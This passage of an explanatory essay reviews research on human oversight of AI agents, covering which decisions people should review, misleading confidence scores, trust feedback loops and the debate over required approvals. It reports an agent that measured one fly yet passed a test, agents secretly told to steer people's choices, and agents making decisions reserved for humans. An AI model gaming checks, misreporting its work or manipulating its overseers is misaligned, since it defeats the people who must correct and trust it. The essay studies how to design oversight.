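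A company can also send only parts of a decision to human reviewers. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the assessment of scientific papers into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. Language models scored all ten, and a rule determined which aspects people should also assess. The rule favours aspects where the AI's scores don't predict how human judgments vary, and where that variation affects the final result. A large gap between human and AI scores is not enough, because some gaps are easy to correct without human review. If an AI rates every paper's clarity two points too high, subtracting two points fixes the error.

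Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference by predicting the average score reviewers gave each paper. With one of the models, predictions from AI scores alone were off by about 0.70 points on average. Using human judgments on all ten aspects reduced the error to 0.481, and combining AI scores with human judgments on just three aspects reduced it to 0.475. Choosing the aspects with the largest expected disagreement between people and AI worked considerably worse.

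No reviewer took part in this test. A language model extracted the human judgments from old reviews, and the method had to predict the scores in those same reviews, which makes the results look better than they would be in practice. The rule also chose the same three aspects for every paper (evidence, originality and significance), so a fixed checklist would have worked equally well.

The rule never chose ethics for people to judge. Fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed ethics, so the rule had almost no variation to learn from. Tan and colleagues recommend that the organisation decide in advance which aspects people must always judge, whatever the score suggests. Always having people judge ethics added one human judgment per paper.

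A bad score can do more damage because it hides errors from everyone. Yorke had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 parliamentary questions into policy topics for *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 study of AI in public services that shares its short title with the paper on AI overseers. Eight versions of the setup each agreed with human coders between 68% and 70% of the time. But when Yorke flagged every answer with a score below 0.99 for review, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41% across the versions.

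In the default setup, the rule flagged 36% of answers, and Yorke's figures imply that these contained about 65% of the errors. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the rule flagged 0.9% of answers, and these contained less than 2% of the errors. One likely reason is that the software sometimes read the score before the model had reached its final answer. A manager who saw only that 0.9% of cases were flagged for review might have concluded that the system was working very well.

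Comparing several AI answers would not have solved the problem. All eight setups agreed on 908 questions, but on 191 of these (21%) their shared answer differed from the human coders'. The coders may have been wrong in some cases, but if people had reviewed only the questions on which the setups disagreed, they would not have seen any of these 191.

Risk scores can also fail when the data change. Yu and colleagues warn that a score developed on one river may be far too low on another, so they added a check for unfamiliar conditions. At ten other river stations, the check sent every case to human reviewers. Reviewing every case was the cheapest policy at eight of them, but only if the reviewers never made mistakes and had unlimited time.

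### Trust as a guide to how much to check

In daily work, developers often use their own trust in the AI to decide what to review, checking the output they doubt and accepting the rest. This is sensible if their trust is accurate, but checking less gives them less evidence about whether it is.

Suppose a person reviews an AI agent's repairs. Each review costs $5 and catches half of the faults, and each uncaught fault costs $500. Reviewing is then worthwhile if more than 2% of the repairs are faulty. The true rate is 5%, so each review saves an average of $12.50, or $7.50 after its cost. But because she catches only half of the faults, there is a 60% chance that she finds none in her first 20 reviews. If she concludes that the rate is below 2% and stops reviewing, she loses an average of $7.50 on every later repair and gets no new review results that could correct her estimate.

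Too little trust is easier to correct, because she keeps reviewing and can learn from the results. If the true rate is 1% and she believes it is 5%, after 200 repairs she has caught about one fault when she expected five. She has wasted some money on reviews, but she now has a reason to check less.

The loop is most dangerous for faults that go unnoticed without review, such as a security hole. In the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who received no feedback kept following an adviser that was always wrong, which supports part of this account. Evidence from daily work is weaker. Anthropic attributes the gradual rise in auto-approval among experienced users to accumulating trust, but it did not measure their trust or whether it was accurate.

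Random review breaks the loop because what the developer learns about no longer depends on her trust. Suppose her company reviews 100 of its 2,000 repairs a year, chosen at random. If 5% are faulty, the reviews have a 92% chance of catching at least one fault, and they cost $500 and save an average of $1,250. If only 1% are faulty, they save an average of $250, so the company has in effect paid the other $250 to learn that its trust was justified. It has to keep reviewing because a new model or a new kind of task can change the fault rate.

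Random review doesn't help with faults that reviewers can't recognise. Reviewers will miss these faults and trust the agent even more, so the company still needs seeded errors.

Mitchell and colleagues describe the risk of another feedback loop but do not show that it has occurred. AI companies use people's approvals to judge and train their agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even harder.

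### Should anyone require human review?

Few people who study AI agents want a person to approve every action. They disagree about what should take the place of those approvals.

Anthropic argues that people need to be able to intervene when it matters. It opposes rules that would require approval of each action, because these would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. Its main evidence is that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic wants people to skip many nearly worthless reviews and focus their attention where it can change the outcome.

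The strongest objection is that being able to intervene doesn't help a person who doesn't notice the problem. By early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people can watch closely for that long. Interrupting also doesn't help after the AI has taken an action that can't be undone. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release, and that its findings may not apply to fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

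Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research want AI companies to disclose which decisions an agent may never make by itself, such as starting a large training run, deploying a model inside the company or shutting agents down. Companies would also report any case in which an agent made such a decision anyway. The argument is that even a small chance of preventing a severe and permanent error justifies an expensive human review. AI monitors might not catch such an error, because they may share the blind spots of the agents they check.

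Requiring a person to approve a decision doesn't guarantee that the person really makes it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents were secretly told to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. They don't say how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the agents' influence may be smaller than that figure suggests. They suggest planting flawed proposals among the real ones and reporting how many the decision-makers reject. This would be hard to do well because such decisions are rare. If executives rejected eight of ten planted proposals in a year, their true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. As agents speed up the rest of the work, waiting for a person also puts a company at a greater disadvantage to its competitors, which gives it a reason to shorten the list of decisions that need human review.

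*The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, argues that a person added to the process can intervene usefully only if they understand the agent, can see what it is doing and can control it. Makers of agents tend to provide a pause button but neglect to help people understand the agent and see what it is doing. In one example, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Anyone checking how they reached the answer had to read all of those messages, which together were as long as a research paper.

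Reading only the answer can mislead reviewers too. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent's averages were close enough to the correct ones to pass the test, but it had measured one fly and used it to represent the whole group. A researcher discovered this only by examining the agent's steps. Passi and Singh therefore want software to link each part of a result to the work behind it, and employers to give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent. Otherwise, they warn, reviewers become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

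Their evidence is stronger for the problem than for the solution. The fieldwork comes from one laboratory, whose staff were testing agents and had more reason to examine the steps than most users do. They did not measure whether their proposed features help people catch more errors. The experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they would, since showing people a score for each reasoning step did not reduce the number of wrong answers they accepted. Passi and Singh agree that reviewing every action would remove much of an agent's value, but they offer no way to calculate how much review is enough.

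Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who supervise agents all day lose the attention and skill they need to do it well, so requiring more approvals could make review worse. Samir Passi is an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend grouping related actions for review, having people record their own view before they see the agent's, and setting aside regular time for work without AI. If a reviewer misses a planted error, the employer could give the reviewer a break, a different task or more training.

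Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often as part of a long plan. This difference explains why adapting may be harder, but not how much skill people will lose. Much of their evidence on agents comes from early studies and people's own reports. The remedies also have drawbacks. People may dislike tools that make them stop and think, and employers could use records of reviewers' attention to judge their performance.

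Much of this disagreement is testable. Researchers could randomly assign developers to approve every action, approve only irreversible ones, or watch the agent and interrupt it when needed, and then plant the same faults in all three groups. Half of each group could use software that links results to the agent's steps. Comparing the harm prevented with the time spent would show which arrangement is worth the time, at least for faults like the planted ones. To learn whether supervision wears developers down, the researchers would have to follow them for months.
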